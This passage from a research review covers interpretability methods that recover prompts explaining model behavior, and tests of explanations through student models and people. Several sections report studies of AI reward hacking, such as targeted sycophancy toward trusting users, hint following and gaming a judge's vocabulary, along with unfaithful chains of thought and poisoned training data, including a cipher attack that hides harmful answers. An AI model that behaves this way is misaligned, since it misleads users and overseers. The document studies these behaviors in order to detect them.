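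A readable prompt can also fail to reproduce the behavior. OPRO's prompts were fluent, for example an instruction to be a "strict numeric puzzle solver", but they fit the numbers worse than an empty prompt. GPT-5.4-mini had to guess from examples in which it could detect no pattern. Methods that rely on a model detecting a pattern in the transcripts work when there is one it can detect. When Hu and colleagues instead told the teacher to use only the digits 6 and 7, OPRO found the rule in all five runs, as did SALVE.

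### When the student learns nothing

Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with four models and also trained a student on each dataset. The two Llama students hardly changed their favorite animals, but SALVE still recovered prompts that named the teacher's animal from those students' training data.

SALVE can find a prompt about the animal even when training on the same data doesn't give the student a preference for it, because the search and the training solve different problems. SALVE holds the weights fixed and looks for a prompt that minimizes the loss, which is the one about the animal. Training keeps an ordinary prompt and changes the student's weights. Many changes to the weights would make the teacher's numbers more probable, and most of them need not affect what the model says about animals.

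Hu and colleagues tested this idea by making the student's training more like learning a new prompt. In one version, they added 16 meaningless tokens to the system prompt during training and evaluation, which gave the training more places to store something like an instruction. In another, they trained only the embeddings. Both changes strengthened subliminal learning and produced it even in the Llama models. As a control, they trained an equally large set of weights at the output end of the network, which did not have a comparable effect.

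Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain the failures differently. In their account, the teacher's prompt shifts its activations in a nearly constant direction, like a steering vector, and the student learns a similar shift. When they removed this direction from a prompted teacher's activations while it generated numbers, students trained on those numbers lost nearly all of the effect. For four of 16 animals (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), adding the direction directly to Qwen did not produce the preference, and no student acquired it. If this account is right, a prompt whose effect is not close to a single constant shift would be recoverable as text but would not transfer through training.

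The evidence on this point conflicts. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, report that training a steering vector on a prompted teacher's data fails. Their Llama students also named the target animal almost every time after training, whereas Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1. Such large differences between studies of related models suggest that training details have effects researchers have not yet fully identified.

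The Llama result means that a recovered prompt can explain where the data came from without explaining the model trained on them. "Loves cats" correctly described the Llama teacher but not the student, which kept choosing other animals. Recovered prompts matched student behavior better in a further experiment with Qwen, where Hu and colleagues diluted the teacher's numbers with numbers unrelated to any animal. SALVE stopped naming the animal at about the same dilution at which students stopped acquiring the preference.

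### Teachers that no prompt describes

The identifiability result assumes that a prompt produced the data. Hu and colleagues also tried teachers whose preference came from a steering vector, added at every text position and in nearly every layer. No prompt generated these numbers, so there is no reason for the best-fitting prompt to mention the animal. SALVE's final prompt contained the animal's name in 22 of 108 runs, with four runs for each combination of nine animals and three models. In another 36 runs, the search tried a prompt with the name but chose one without it.

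Those 36 runs are a problem for the whole approach. More computing power would not obviously help, since the search had the better explanation and discarded it because a more generic text fit the numbers better. Hu and colleagues suggest that a single prompt is much less expressive than a change to the weights, so describing the effects of fine-tuning in a prompt is like compressing a picture until only its most prominent features remain. They propose recovering several prompts, each for a different part of the data.

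Even 22 is a generous count, because a program only checks whether the word appears. One successful prompt for a dog-loving teacher asks whether all dogs should be spayed or neutered. Another, for eagles, repeatedly lists the names of birds of prey. An investigator might guess from these prompts that dogs or eagles matter, but would not learn that the teacher prefers them.

### Invented details

SALVE's prompts also contain things that have no basis in the target's behavior. This was clearest in an experiment on preference data, which are pairs of answers with one marked as better. Hu and colleagues started with 740,000 ordinary pairs and scored them using a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues, which measures how much a chosen prompt, such as an instruction to be extremely sycophantic, increases a model's preference for the answer marked as better. They kept the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs.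 These pairs look unrelated to the prompt, but models trained on them become more sycophantic, including models unrelated to the one used for scoring.

One prompt that SALVE recovered from the sycophancy data using OLMo-3-7B contains a promise to only compliment the user, followed by a warning about being "very judgmental about carbs". Another, recovered using Qwen, specifies sarcastic comments in 90% of replies and cat pictures in 5%. Neither carbs nor cat pictures appear in the prompt used to select the data.

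To score these texts, Hu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 read each one and make five guesses about how training on the data would change a model. A judge then checked whether any guess was right. The average success rate was 0.65 for sycophancy and 0.75 for a second dataset, which they had selected with a prompt about an evil AI that wants to harm people. Prompts from randomly chosen pairs, a useful control, nearly always scored zero. But one of those runs returned an empty prompt, and Claude still guessed sycophancy in four of ten attempts. With five guesses, it can easily name a common problem like sycophancy by chance. On the evil AI dataset, one recovered prompt got a perfect score despite being nearly incoherent, but it contained the phrase "You evil Hack".

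Success here means that the text conveyed the right idea to the model reading it, but the rest of the text may still be false. For example, the Qwen prompt would mislead someone who took it literally into looking for cat pictures. One remedy would be to delete each sentence in turn and recompute the loss to see which sentences matter.

Hu and colleagues used SALVE on an attack that teaches a model a cipher and then fine-tunes it on harmful answers written in that cipher, so that the data look innocent. In every setting, at least one of four runs produced a prompt that contained harmful instructions or touched on harmful topics. With Google's Gemma model, the prompts were often statements about refusing harmful requests, perhaps because Gemma's safety training affects how it puts the soft prompt into words. Such prompts are enough to warn that something is wrong with the data, but they describe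 nearly the opposite of what the data teach, which is to comply with harmful requests.

### Searching for prompts that earn reward

SALVE searches for a prompt that imitates existing data, while a related method searches for one that scores highly on a task. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reward functions have flaws, and a model may learn to exploit them instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Any strategy the model learns is stored in its weights, where nobody can read it.

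In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) propose improving the system prompt instead of changing the weights, so that any new strategy has to be in the text. They use GEPA, a prompt optimizer from Agrawal and colleagues (2025). The model that does the task answers many questions under the current prompt. A second model sees the questions, answers and rewards, and writes a better prompt. GEPA keeps the best prompts and repeats the cycle.

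They tried this in three settings with deliberately flawed rewards:

- **Hinted questions.** Half of a set of multiple-choice questions come with a hint that points to a wrong answer, and the reward favors following the hint.
- **Targeted sycophancy.** Simulated users ask about false or speculative ideas. The reward favors agreement, but only with users whose past conversations show that they trust AI advice uncritically.
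- **Word chains.** The model links words through common phrases (rock to roll, roll to dice) and then criticizes its own chain. Another model grades the work and reads the criticism, so admitting a mistake can cost points.

For targeted sycophancy, one optimized prompt instructs the model to check the user's history and sort the user into one of two types. The model should debunk the suspicion for users who consult professionals and check facts, and confirm it as objectively true for users who act on advice without review. A model trained by reinforcement learning in the same setting sometimes wrote in its chain of thought that it didn't believe what it was telling the user, but it very rarely mentioned that it was treating trusting users differently.

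In all three settings, prompts that caused frequent hacking usually described the hack. Trained models that hacked about as often described it less consistently in their chains of thought. The comparison somewhat favors prompts, because Biddulph and Carroll chose settings in which a model can hack without reasoning about it first. By contrast, a model that exploits a bug in a programming task usually has to plan, and its plan tends to appear in its reasoning.

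### Deleting the lines about hacking

An optimized prompt can be edited, so Biddulph and Carroll had a language model remove the instructions that described hacking and keep the rest. This generally lowered the flawed reward, improved performance on the task the designers intended, and made hacking less frequent. In the sycophancy example, the edited prompt no longer mentioned the two types of user and kept only the advice to cite the lack of scientific evidence and recommend therapy.

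Deleting lines is a stronger check than reading the prompt, because if the hacking had continued unchanged, its cause would have been somewhere else in the text. The deletions also exposed instructions that cause hacking without describing it. One told the model that it was a "logic engine designed to interact with a grading script". When the hint was a fake script that seemed to mark a certain answer as correct, this instruction made the model copy that answer more often, even though it sounds like harmless role-play. Another instruction called for jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID", and it tended to make the model support users' delusions with pseudoscience.

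*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports a comparable case from a commercial system that looks for defects. A change to the prompt raised the share of explanations that a judging model accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same. The new prompt had only adopted vocabulary that the judge was more likely to accept. Few people would guess from reading an instruction about vocabulary that it could more than triple a score. Inspecting a prompt is therefore most reliable when combined with a test of what each instruction does.

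### Whether the prompt explains what training would teach

An optimized prompt can reveal incentives that would also affect a model trained with reinforcement learning, because both methods respond to the same reward. In targeted sycophancy, for example, the prompts often directed skeptical users to mental health professionals, and the reward function included a criterion for suggesting that such users talk to a human. Finding such an incentive may be enough for someone who wants to repair a flawed reward function before training, even if the prompt doesn't show what reinforcement learning would have put into the weights.

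Claims about a particular trained model need more than that. In two of the three settings, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did, so the trained models had learned something that the prompts lacked. Some of it may be hard to put into words, and some may be easy to describe but hard to find, since GEPA makes a few large revisions whereas training makes many small ones. The second model can only write down strategies that it identifies in the transcripts. OPRO works in much the same way, and it found nothing in the number lists.

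A prompt can also omit a behavior because the model already has it. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model often skipped the self-criticism even before optimization, so an optimized prompt did not have to include an instruction to skip it. Because the prompt describes a change from the starting model, an auditor who reads only the prompt will miss any hacking the starting model already does.

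Wahi argues that the flaws a method exploits in a reward depend on which behaviors the method can reach, where the reward is mistaken, and how much the method searches. Changing the weights does not always lead to worse exploits than changing the prompt, since a single added line may be enough to trigger an exploit the model was already close to. But if the two methods reach different behaviors, they can settle on different exploits of the same flaw.

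Biddulph and Carroll narrowed the difference by showing GEPA example answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. This raised the prompts' reward, even when the examples left out the model's chain of thought. Using these examples also makes the prompt a candidate explanation of that specific model, which a transfer test can check. In that test, the trained model is the target, and the original model with the prompt is the recipient.

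As with the rhyming model, the comparison should go question by question rather than by averages, and it should concentrate on cases where the prompt's prediction could easily be wrong. Under the sycophancy prompt, the model's response depends on whether the user checks advice with others. So one could add a single doctor's visit to a trusting user's history and see whether the trained model switches from agreement to debunking at the same point as the prompted one. If it doesn't, the prompt describes a way to earn the reward, but not the one the trained model uses.

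## Explanations given to a second model as reasoning or as training material

A chain of thought addresses a single question, whereas a description such as "this model flatters its users" applies to any question. Researchers who give a chain of thought to a second model therefore test that model on the same question. They can also train the second model on examples with explanations attached, usually withholding the explanations during the test.

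### Moving reasoning between models

Pal and colleagues worked with five reasoning models. The smallest was Nvidia's Nemotron, with 1.5 billion weights. The others were OpenThinker (7 billion), OpenAI's GPT-OSS (20 billion), and QwQ and DAPO (32 billion each). All five write their reasoning in a separate section, so a researcher can replace it with other text and let the model go on to its answer. Pal and colleagues filled the section in four ways:

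- **Empty:** no text at all.
- **Default:** the model's own reasoning.
- **Transfer:** another model's reasoning.
- **Ensemble:** reasoning that several models write together. Two models propose short continuations, a third picks the one it finds least surprising, and the process repeats.

One hundred questions came from MedCalc-Bench, where a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a clinical value. Another 100 came from 20 instruction-induction tasks, including 12 new and harder ones, such as finding the word with the most vowels and counting its consonants.

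Accuracy measures how often a model's answers are correct, while consistency measures how often two models give the same answer after reading the same reasoning. Two models that both calculate 30 when the correct value is 25 are consistent but wrong. Consistency is the more relevant score for a transfer test, because a good explanation of a model that makes mistakes should lead a second model to make the same mistakes.

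Shared reasoning raised consistency from 25% to 66% on MedCalc-Bench and from 54% to 62% on instruction induction. The MedCalc-Bench increase is large even compared with how often a single model agrees with itself. When a model reasoned about the same medical question twice, once always choosing the most probable next token and once sampling, its answers matched only 20% to about 50% of the time.

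Much of the agreement was on wrong answers. With shared reasoning, average accuracy on MedCalc-Bench never exceeded 41%, and two models can't agree on the correct answer more often than they give it. So in at least 25 of the 66 percentage points of agreement, both models gave the same wrong answer.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MedCalc-Bench after Pal and colleagues removed stated answers from the reasoning. Each column shows the results for one model that was given the reasoning.

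| Reasoning from | Nemotron | OpenThinker | GPT-OSS | QwQ | DAPO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (empty) | 10 | 18 | 45 | 36 | 38 | 29 |
| The model itself | 14 | 24 | 43 | 38 | 41 | 32 |
| Nemotron | 14 | 15 | 24 | 30 | 34 | 23 |
| OpenThinker | 21 | 24 | 26 | 26 | 25 | 24 |
| GPT-OSS | 26 | 44 | 43 | 40 | 44 | 39 |
| QwQ | 34 | 37 | 39 | 38 | 37 | 37 |
| DAPO | 31 | 40 | 39 | 40 | 41 | 38 |
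| Best ensemble | 39 | 37 | 41 | 41 | 40 | 40 |

Nemotron's reasoning lowered average accuracy to 23%, from 29% with no reasoning. GPT-OSS's accuracy fell from 45% to 24%. GPT-OSS would have scored much higher if it had ignored the poor reasoning, so the drop shows that the text affected its answers.

Deleting the stated answers lowered accuracy most for the smallest model, Nemotron, which got 39% right with GPT-OSS's complete reasoning and 26% after the deletions. The average over all five models fell only from 41% to 39%.

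The deletions may still leave nearly everything a capable recipient needs. If a chain of thought about body mass index ends with "divide 81 by 1.8 squared" and "the answer is 25", deleting the last sentence leaves the recipient with one line of arithmetic. A stricter version of the test would also delete the last few steps and report how consistency changes as it removes more of the reasoning.

### Consistency, training and readers' ratings

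Pal and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train two small models on medical calculations, and gave the same five recipients each model's reasoning from before and after training. For a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights, consistency rose from 0.11 to 0.39, but the recipients' accuracy stayed flat, at 0.30 before and 0.29 after. The model's reasoning led recipients to the same answer more often after training, but that answer was no more likely to be correct. For a Llama model, consistency rose from 0.25 to 0.46 and the recipients' accuracy rose from 0.25 to 0.44.

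A small study tested whether reasoning that makes models agree also seems clearer to people. Fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare rated chains of thought for clarity and how easy they were to follow, said how confident they were that they had understood them, and ranked the explanations. More consistent reasoning received better ratings, and consistency predicted the ratings better than accuracy did.

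Pal and colleagues advise caution because the study compared only four conditions. Two unrelated rankings of four items match perfectly one time in 24. The comparison with accuracy is even weaker, because average accuracy differed by only two or three points between conditions. The participants also didn't use the explanations to calculate anything, because many lacked the medical knowledge to do so. Their ratings therefore measure how plausible the explanations seemed. A test of usefulness would need participants with that knowledge to use the explanations in a task.

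### Copying, continuing and already knowing

A model given another model's reasoning can reach the right answer by copying it from that reasoning, by continuing an unfinished argument, or by using what it already knew. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated these cases by cutting each chain of thought into ten pieces and giving recipients increasingly long opening portions. Recipients either had to answer at once or could continue reasoning first. Three stronger models supplied the reasoning and four weaker ones received it.

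On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers, recipients given the complete reasoning did almost exactly as well as the model that wrote it. This included a Qwen model that solved only 16% of the problems by itself. But when recipients had to answer immediately, they were mostly copying, since 94.5% of their first correct answers came at or after the point where the reasoning stated the answer.

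When they could continue reasoning, 88% of first correct answers came before that point. Cheng and colleagues examined 494 such cases, in which the recipient could not solve the problem without help. In about half, the text supplied a general approach, such as a useful equation or a way to divide the problem into cases. In nearly all the others, it supplied intermediate results.

The other two benchmarks gave different pictures:

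- **MMLU-Pro**, a multiple-choice test of knowledge: even when recipients had to answer at once, 64% of first correct answers came before the reasoning gave the answer. Recipients already differed in accuracy before they saw any reasoning, so part of their success came from their own knowledge.
- **ZebraLogic**, a set of logic puzzles whose solutions have many parts: recipients that had to answer at once had seen 83% of the parts on average when they first got a puzzle right. Those that could continue reasoning had seen 38%.

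These results make it risky to judge reasoning by the receiving model's final accuracy. *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability* (2026) also objects that this score mixes the quality of the reasoning with the ability of the receiving model. *CoT-X* (2025) found that reasoning transfers better within a model family than between families. Transfer between families also depended on direction, as reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 models helped Qwen3 models more than Qwen3 reasoning helped DeepSeek-R1 models. A failed transfer may therefore be due to a poor match between the two models.

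Agreement between recipients is also weak evidence that an answer is right. Cheng and colleagues tried stopping the reasoning as soon as two recipients gave the same answer. When recipients had to answer immediately, accuracy on AIME was 27 points below that of the model that wrote the reasoning. Requiring four recipients to agree at two consecutive steps removed the loss.

### Why transferred reasoning need not explain the first model

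A second model can reach the first model's answer by copying it, continuing the explanation or using prior knowledge, regardless of how the first model got that answer. Suppose a multiple-choice question includes a hint that points to B. The first model picks B because of the hint, then writes an argument for B that doesn't mention it. A second model that sees only the argument also picks B, so the transfer succeeds. But anyone who believed the argument would wrongly expect the first model to pick B without the hint. Asking the first model again without the hint would expose this error, but giving the argument to more models would not. Cheng and colleagues warn against treating successful transfer as evidence that an explanation is faithful.

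The MedCalc-Bench results contain a possible example. GPT-OSS was about as accurate with an empty reasoning section (45%) as with its own reasoning (43%), but giving that reasoning to OpenThinker raised OpenThinker's accuracy from 18% to 44%. The reasoning seems to have helped OpenThinker much more than it helped GPT-OSS. These are averages, so GPT-OSS may have needed its reasoning on some questions and been misled by it on others. It could also have worked through some steps in its answer when the reasoning section was empty.

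Reasoning also contains a lot of information about the question that isn't specific to the model that wrote it. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Llama's reasoning improved a judge's predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points and of other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, about three quarters as much.

### The teacher-student measure

A chain of thought that contains the answer to one question may be useless for the next. Withholding explanations at test time is one way to keep them from leaking answers. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) does this by training a student model to imitate a teacher model. One copy of the student trains on the teacher's inputs and outputs, and a second copy trains on the same examples plus the teacher's explanations. Both then predict the teacher's outputs on new inputs without explanations.

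agreement = share of new inputs on which the student's output equals the teacher's

value of the explanations = agreement after training with them − agreement after training without them

The correct answers don't enter into this. If the teacher misjudges an input, a good student misjudges it in the same way.

Pruthi and colleagues illustrate the idea with a university admissions committee, whose decisions applicants try to predict from past cases. Suppose the committee admits people who have both high grades and a research project, but a student who has seen a few past decisions concludes that only grades matter. Of ten new applicants, six have high grades, and three of those six also have a project. The student predicts six admissions and the committee makes three, so they agree on seven of the ten cases.

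A second student studies the same past decisions, but the rejections of people with high grades come with the note "no research project". This student learns both conditions and agrees with the committee on all ten. The notes raise agreement from seven cases to ten, or by 30 percentage points.

If the first student is given several hundred past decisions, it will probably notice the role of projects without help, and the same notes will not help it. Nor will they help a student who suspected from the start that projects mattered. So the measure gives the value of an explanation to a particular student with a particular amount of data.

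### Highlights as training material

In the experiments, the explanations were highlighted words. For sentiment analysis, the teacher was a BERT model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Standard methods highlighted the 10% of words that seemed most important to each decision. One method used BERT's attention weights, which determine how much the network draws on each word.

Student models used the highlights in one of two ways. In attention regularization, training pushed the student's attention toward the highlighted words. In multitask learning, the student learned to predict both the teacher's output and the highlighted words.

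The table shows percent agreement with the teacher for three students that learned from attention-based highlights through attention regularization. In the last column, the target is perfect agreement.

| Student | Training examples | Without | With | Gain in points | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1,000 | 91.5 | 93.9 | 2.4 | 28% |
| BERT-base | 2,000 | 92.6 | 95.2 | 2.6 | 35% |
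| BERT-large | 1,000 | 92.6 | 94.0 | 1.4 | 19% |
| BERT-large | 2,000 | 93.0 | 95.4 | 2.4 | 34% |
| BiLSTM with attention | 1,000 | 78.2 | 81.1 | 2.9 | 13% |
| BiLSTM with attention | 2,000 | 82.1 | 84.6 | 2.5 | 14% |

The BiLSTM, an older type of network, gained the most points with 1,000 examples but closed the smallest share of its gap. Both measures are valid, but they rank the students differently, so a report of such an experiment should include the raw agreement rates.

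More data usually reduced the benefit, though not in every row above. With explanations from human experts on film reviews, the gain fell from 6.0 points at 600 examples to 2.9 at 1,200. For a teacher that answers questions about a passage, highlights linking words in the question to words in the passage added 7.9 points at 250 examples and 2.9 at 4,000, but gave no benefit at 16,000. An explanation that adds nothing with that much data may still be correct, because the student may have learned the same thing from the examples.

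### Codes, random highlights and the teacher's mistakes

Removing the explanations before the test protects against a simple form of cheating. An explainer could highlight the first words of every positive review and the next few words of every negative one. Anyone who saw the highlights could tell the verdict without learning anything about how the teacher reaches it. Pruthi and colleagues included such highlights as a control. For the BERT-base student with 1,000 examples and attention regularization, these highlights lowered agreement with the teacher from 91.5% to 82.8%.

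During training, the teacher could also leak information by passing on all its weights as its "explanation", which would let the student copy it perfectly. Pruthi and colleagues rule this out by allowing only formats that people can read. This restriction would also exclude the number lists in subliminal learning.

Random highlights were an important control. A BiLSTM without attention, trained on 4,000 examples with multitask learning, agreed with the teacher 71.1% of the time without explanations, 75.8% with random highlights, and 78.1% with attention-based highlights. Highlights with no information about which words mattered therefore produced 4.7 points of the 7.0-point gain, perhaps because learning a second task was useful in itself.

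A student may also agree with an accurate teacher because it has learned the task, not because it has learned about the teacher. The BERT teacher classified 93.5% of the reviews correctly, so a student that ignored the teacher and judged every review correctly would agree with it 93.5% of the time. That is more than the BERT-base student achieved after 1,000 examples without explanations. Highlights that draw attention to phrases like "poorly acted" may simply make the student better at judging reviews. Reporting agreement separately for the reviews the teacher got wrong would show whether the student had learned anything specific to the teacher.

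When Pruthi and colleagues tested people, they chose the reviews so that the teacher had misjudged half of them. Thirty crowdworkers studied 40 reviews with highlights and then guessed the teacher's verdicts on 20 new ones without highlights. Average accuracy was 69% after attention-based highlights, 68% after highlights from LIME (another common method) and 75% after random highlights. The differences were not statistically significant, so the study gives no evidence that highlights that help a network learn will also help a person.

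### Explanations optimized for teaching

If a student's success measures the quality of an explanation, a computer can search for explanations that make students succeed. Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, built such a system. It leaves the teacher unchanged and trains a separate explainer, which decides how to turn the teacher's attention weights into highlights:

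1. The student takes a training step toward the teacher's answers and highlights.
2. The system measures how well the updated student predicts the teacher on other examples, without explanations.
3. It adjusts the explainer in the direction that would have made the student's predictions better, and then repeats the cycle.

The mathematics is one optimization inside another. Let φ stand for the explainer's settings and θ for the student's weights. The inner problem finds the student that results from training with a given explainer:

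θ\*(φ) = the θ that minimizes [disagreement with the teacher's answers + β × mismatch with the highlights from φ]

The constant β sets how much the highlights count. The outer problem is to choose φ so that the student θ\*(φ) disagrees with the teacher as little as possible on examples outside the training set. Training a student from scratch for every small change in φ would take far too long, so the system alternates between single steps on the two problems.

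The explainer for film reviews had only 48 settings, one for each of the teacher's attention heads, the parallel units that compute attention weights. Each setting controlled how much its head influenced the highlights, so the explainer couldn't freely compose a secret message. The table shows median agreement with the teacher, in percent, after different amounts of training data.

| Explanations | 500 examples | 1,000 examples | 2,000 examples |
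|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 83.4 | 84.8 |
| Gradient × input | 84.8 | 81.2 | 83.8 |
| Attention, last layer | 80.9 | 83.2 | 91.5 |
| Attention, all layers | 83.0 | 85.7 | 90.1 |
| Optimized attention | 91.5 | 92.6 | 92.8 |

The optimized explanations worked best at every training size, and the student learned more from 500 examples with them than from 2,000 without. The ranking of the standard methods depended on the training size, so testing only one size could have made either gradient × input or last-layer attention look better. Gradient × input, which scores words by how sensitive the output is to them, came second with 500 examples but did worse than no explanation with 1,000 or 2,000. Last-layer attention did slightly worse than no explanation with 500 examples and almost as well as the optimized explanations with 2,000.

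The improvement was much smaller for image classification, at about 2 points with 2,250 training images and less than 1 point with 9,000.

High agreement between student and teacher is less informative when the explainer was optimized for it, because the explainer may have found what suits this kind of student. Fernandes and colleagues therefore also compared the highlights with words that people had marked in film reviews. The optimized highlights matched these words better than highlights from the standard methods did. This makes them more plausible, but it doesn't show that the teacher relied on the highlighted words. Ablating those words would test that more directly.

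Both studies are now dated. Their teachers were small networks built for narrow tasks, and a highlight doesn't state any general claim about a model. Researchers later used the same method of testing an explanation on a student network to select chess concepts from AlphaZero before teaching them to people. A current version could fine-tune one student on a language model's answers and another on the same answers plus a written account of the model's behavior, then compare the two students on new questions.

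### Students that see the explanations during the test

Jingyi Sun's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, includes a related experiment, first published in 2025, with two small, early language models, BERT and BART. The student, which Sun and colleagues call an agent model, has the same architecture as the teacher and learns to predict the teacher's outputs, but it sees explanations in both training and testing.

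The teachers handled two tasks that involve comparing two texts, deciding whether one sentence follows from another and checking a claim against evidence. The study compared three kinds of highlights: single words, pairs of words (one from each text) and pairs of longer phrases. Three methods produced each kind, and the agents always saw about the same number of highlighted words.

Pairs of phrases were the most useful kind of explanation in most of the 12 combinations of model, task and method. They raised the agent's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 100, by up to 7.9 points. The largest gain, 8.3 points, came from highlighting single words.

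The placement of the highlights affected the ranking. For BERT on the first task, with highlights from the integrated gradients method, marking phrase pairs inside the text added 4.2 points and marking single words added 1.3. When the researchers instead listed the same highlights after the text, phrase pairs added 3.5 points and single words 3.7. The information about the teacher was the same either way, so this difference reflects how well the agent could use it.

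Sun and colleagues argue that showing highlights during the test is safe because highlights only repeat words already in the input, but the choice of words can reveal the teacher's output, as the coded highlights of Pruthi and colleagues demonstrate. Such a code can also arise unintentionally. If a teacher's highlights tend to include "not" when it finds a contradiction, an agent can learn to infer the verdict from the highlighting. The experiment also compared the agents with one that saw no highlights, and adding an agent with random highlights would show how much of the gain came from the highlights' content.

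The thesis gives a second reason not to equate an explanation's usefulness to an agent with its faithfulness. The researchers also masked the highlighted words and checked how often the teacher changed its prediction. On this test, phrase pairs never came first, and single words did best in 7 of the 12 combinations. Phrases include surrounding words that give the agent context but the teacher may not need for its decision.

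## People taught what a machine has learned

The highlights that helped networks imitate a film-review classifier did not measurably help people. Other researchers designed explanations for human learners from the start, and several tested Michie's criterion by comparing people who studied what a machine had learned with people who studied only examples.

### A rule that students could use but not find

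Muggleton and colleagues used inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces a short list of logical rules instead of a network of weights. Given a family tree and a few examples, such a system can learn that X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of someone who is a parent of Y.

The researchers modeled their tests on schoolchildren's reading comprehension exercises. In the first experiment, 78 cognitive science students read logic programs for four family relations and answered seven questions about each. Some students saw "father" and "mother" in the programs, while others saw meaningless labels. Students who recognized which relation a program defined scored higher. For "ancestor", those who named the relation correctly averaged 5.75 out of 7, compared with 3.08 for those who named it wrongly. However, recognition may not have raised the scores. Stronger students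 would do better at both naming the relation and answering the questions, and asking students to think of a name first did not help them answer.

The second experiment tested Michie's criterion directly. The researchers disguised the grandparent relation as a problem in made-up chemistry, and a program called Metagol learned the rule from a few examples. The 43 participants were students who knew Prolog, the programming language Metagol uses to write its rules.

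- One group of 22 studied the examples, tried to work out the rule and answered seven questions. They then saw Metagol's rule and answered seven similar questions.
- The other 21 did an unrelated task, saw the rule and answered the questions once.

Only one of the 22 students found the rule, and the researchers left that student out of the scores. The remaining 21 in that group averaged 1.76 out of 7 from the examples alone and 5.24 after seeing the rule. The other group averaged 4.33.

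The fairest comparison is between 1.76 and 4.33, because both scores come from people taking the test for the first time. If a perfect score is the target, the rule closed

(4.33 − 1.76) ÷ (7 − 1.76) = 2.57 ÷ 5.24 ≈ 49%

of the gap. The first group's own improvement was larger, but those students had already practiced on similar questions.

The starting score of 1.76 is oddly low. Five of the seven questions only asked whether a relation held, so random guessing on those would have earned 2.5 points on average. Many students probably gave no answer or chose "don't know", and the rule may have helped partly by making them willing to answer.

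Unlike most explanations of neural networks, which are written afterwards to account for the network's behavior, Metagol's rule is what the system uses to classify new cases. The rule is therefore faithful by construction, and the experiment only had to test whether people could use it.

### When a correct rule makes people worse

People cannot always use a correct rule. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, called an explanation harmful if people who study it score lower than people who study only the examples. Their system learned to win at noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) as the first player. Its rules use the idea of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty:

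- **To win in one move:** complete a line.
- **To win in two moves:** make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none. Your opponent can block only one of them.
- **To win in three moves:** make a move that gives you exactly one pair. Once your opponent has blocked it, you should have no pairs but be able to win in two moves.

Trials with undergraduates, German middle-school pupils and online crowdworkers showed no consistent effect. Ai and colleagues suspect that the adults already knew the game too well and that the explanations overwhelmed the pupils. They therefore disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands. Each territory has one or more resources, and a player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Few people would notice that the winning combinations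 match the lines in noughts and crosses exactly.

The researchers selected 58 of 90 crowdworkers, all with initial scores close to average, and split them into two equal groups. Everyone answered 15 questions, five for each length of win. They then practiced on nine positions and saw the right move each time. One group also received explanations in words and pictures. Afterward, both groups answered rotated and mirrored versions of the first 15 questions.

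The explanations made no difference to one-move wins. On two-move wins, the group with explanations did better than the group without (p = 0.028, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time). On three-move wins, the group with explanations got worse (p = 0.005). A common correction for testing three categories lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, which only the three-move result meets. A similar trial with students left only nine people to analyze, two of them without explanations, which is too few to support a conclusion.

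### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues explain the three results with what they call a cognitive window. An explanation helps only if people can learn it and if applying it takes less effort than solving the problem without it.

For the first condition, they model a learner as someone searching through possible sets of rules. Suppose each rule follows one of *m* templates, has at most *j* conditions and draws on *p* basic terms. The number of possible sets of *n* rules is then

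(*m* × *p*¹⁺ʲ)ⁿ

For the Island Game, *m* is 4, *p* is 2 and *j* is 2, so every extra rule multiplies the possibilities by 4 × 2³ = 32. Two rules give 1,024 possibilities, four give about a million and seven give about 34 billion. When participants described their strategies in writing, crowdworkers seldom got beyond the equivalent of two rules and students seldom beyond four, but the three-move strategy takes seven. Ai and colleagues argue that people who read the strategy remember only a fragment of it, and that following a fragment can be worse than playing by instinct.

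The second condition concerns the work of applying a rule, measured by the number of symbols a person has to process. A board counts as 10 symbols, one for the board itself and one for each square. Asking which position a player can reach from that board takes 12. The answer takes 21 because it contains both the old board and the new one, and noting that the search succeeded takes 1, so considering a single move takes 34 in total. The rule for one-move wins takes no less work than the obvious method, so explaining it cannot help. The rule for two-move wins takes less work because the person counts pairs instead of looking ahead through the opponent's replies.

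The cognitive window fits all three results, but this is weak evidence because Ai and colleagues estimated the limits of two and four rules in the same experiment. Three-move positions are also harder than two-move positions, so the length of the rule may not have caused the harm. A better test would estimate people's limits on one task and use them to predict which explanations will be harmful on another.

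How well people can use what a machine has learned also depends on what they have learned before. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught people with no programming background to sort objects by weight. Some learned to merge two sorted rows before learning to sort, and others learned to sort first. Those who learned merging first were better at sorting, and some rediscovered the strategy of dividing a problem into smaller ones. Explanations of merging based on machine-learned rules also helped people switch to better sorting strategies.

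### High ratings without better learning

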